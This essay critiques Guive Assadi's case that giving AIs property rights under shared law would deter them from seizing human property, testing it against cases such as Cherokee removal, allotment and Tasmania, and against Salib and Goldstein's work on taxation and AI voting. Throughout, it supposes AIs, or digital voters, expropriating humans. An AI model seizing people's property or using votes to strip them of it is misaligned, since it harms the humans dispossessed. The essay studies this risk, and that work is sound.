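In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have a reason not to seize human property even if human labour were worthless. He asks why the other 49 states do not take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property, when they could change the constitution and would win a war. His main answer is that the seizure would destroy trust in everyone's property. If AIs owned property under the same law as humans, taking human property would make each AI fear that its own might be taken next.

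This works only if there are many AIs that cannot fully trust one another, because a single dominant system would have no other AIs to alarm. In the essay, last edited in January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a sudden explosion in AI capabilities at 5 to 10 per cent. He expected AIs to enter the human economy gradually and come to depend on its rules.

The dispossession of American Indians is the obvious counterexample, and Assadi tries to explain it. Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, expecting that they would then need less land, so the United States could take most of what they had without harming them. Assadi thinks this policy worked well for many tribes, including the Cherokees. Andrew Jackson then broke the treaties and forced the Cherokees and others to move to Oklahoma. According to Assadi, this hurt Americans too, because other tribes found it harder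 to take American offers seriously and the Indian Wars got worse.

The history supports Assadi less than he suggests. Jefferson's plan was a version of the productive-use argument, close to Vattel's, and it assumed that most of the land would change hands. Allotment, decades after Jackson, took most of the tribes' remaining land without making settlers' titles insecure, because the law had put Indian land in a category of its own. AIs might feel as safe as those settlers did if the law put human land in a separate category.

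Assadi would reply that gradual mixing keeps such a line from forming. He thinks expropriation is most likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one. His clearest example is Tasmania, where he says the colonists had no authorities to negotiate with. That claim needs caution, because the British treated all of Australia as land without owners and were wrong about the Meriam. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* gives him some support by observing that the Māori kept more legal recognition and more land than Aboriginal Australians did. The Māori still lost much of what they had.

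If Assadi is right about trust, humans should hold their land under the same law as AIs, since everyone would then have a stake in upholding that law. But ordinary property can be sold, and Canada's and Argentina's safeguards against a gradual buyout depend on giving communal land a special status. A minimum protection for every community that depends on its land, human or digital, would avoid some of this conflict, but AIs would have little reason to defend it if few of them ever needed it.

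A majority can also take land without threatening anybody else's title, for example by taxing fields until farmers have to sell. Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse case, in which a human government taxes AIs so heavily that their property rights mean little. They note that few governments tax foreign companies this heavily, because doing so would end a profitable trade. Digital voters who gained nothing from trading with humans would not have that reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein do not firmly predict whether giving AIs the vote would make humans safer.
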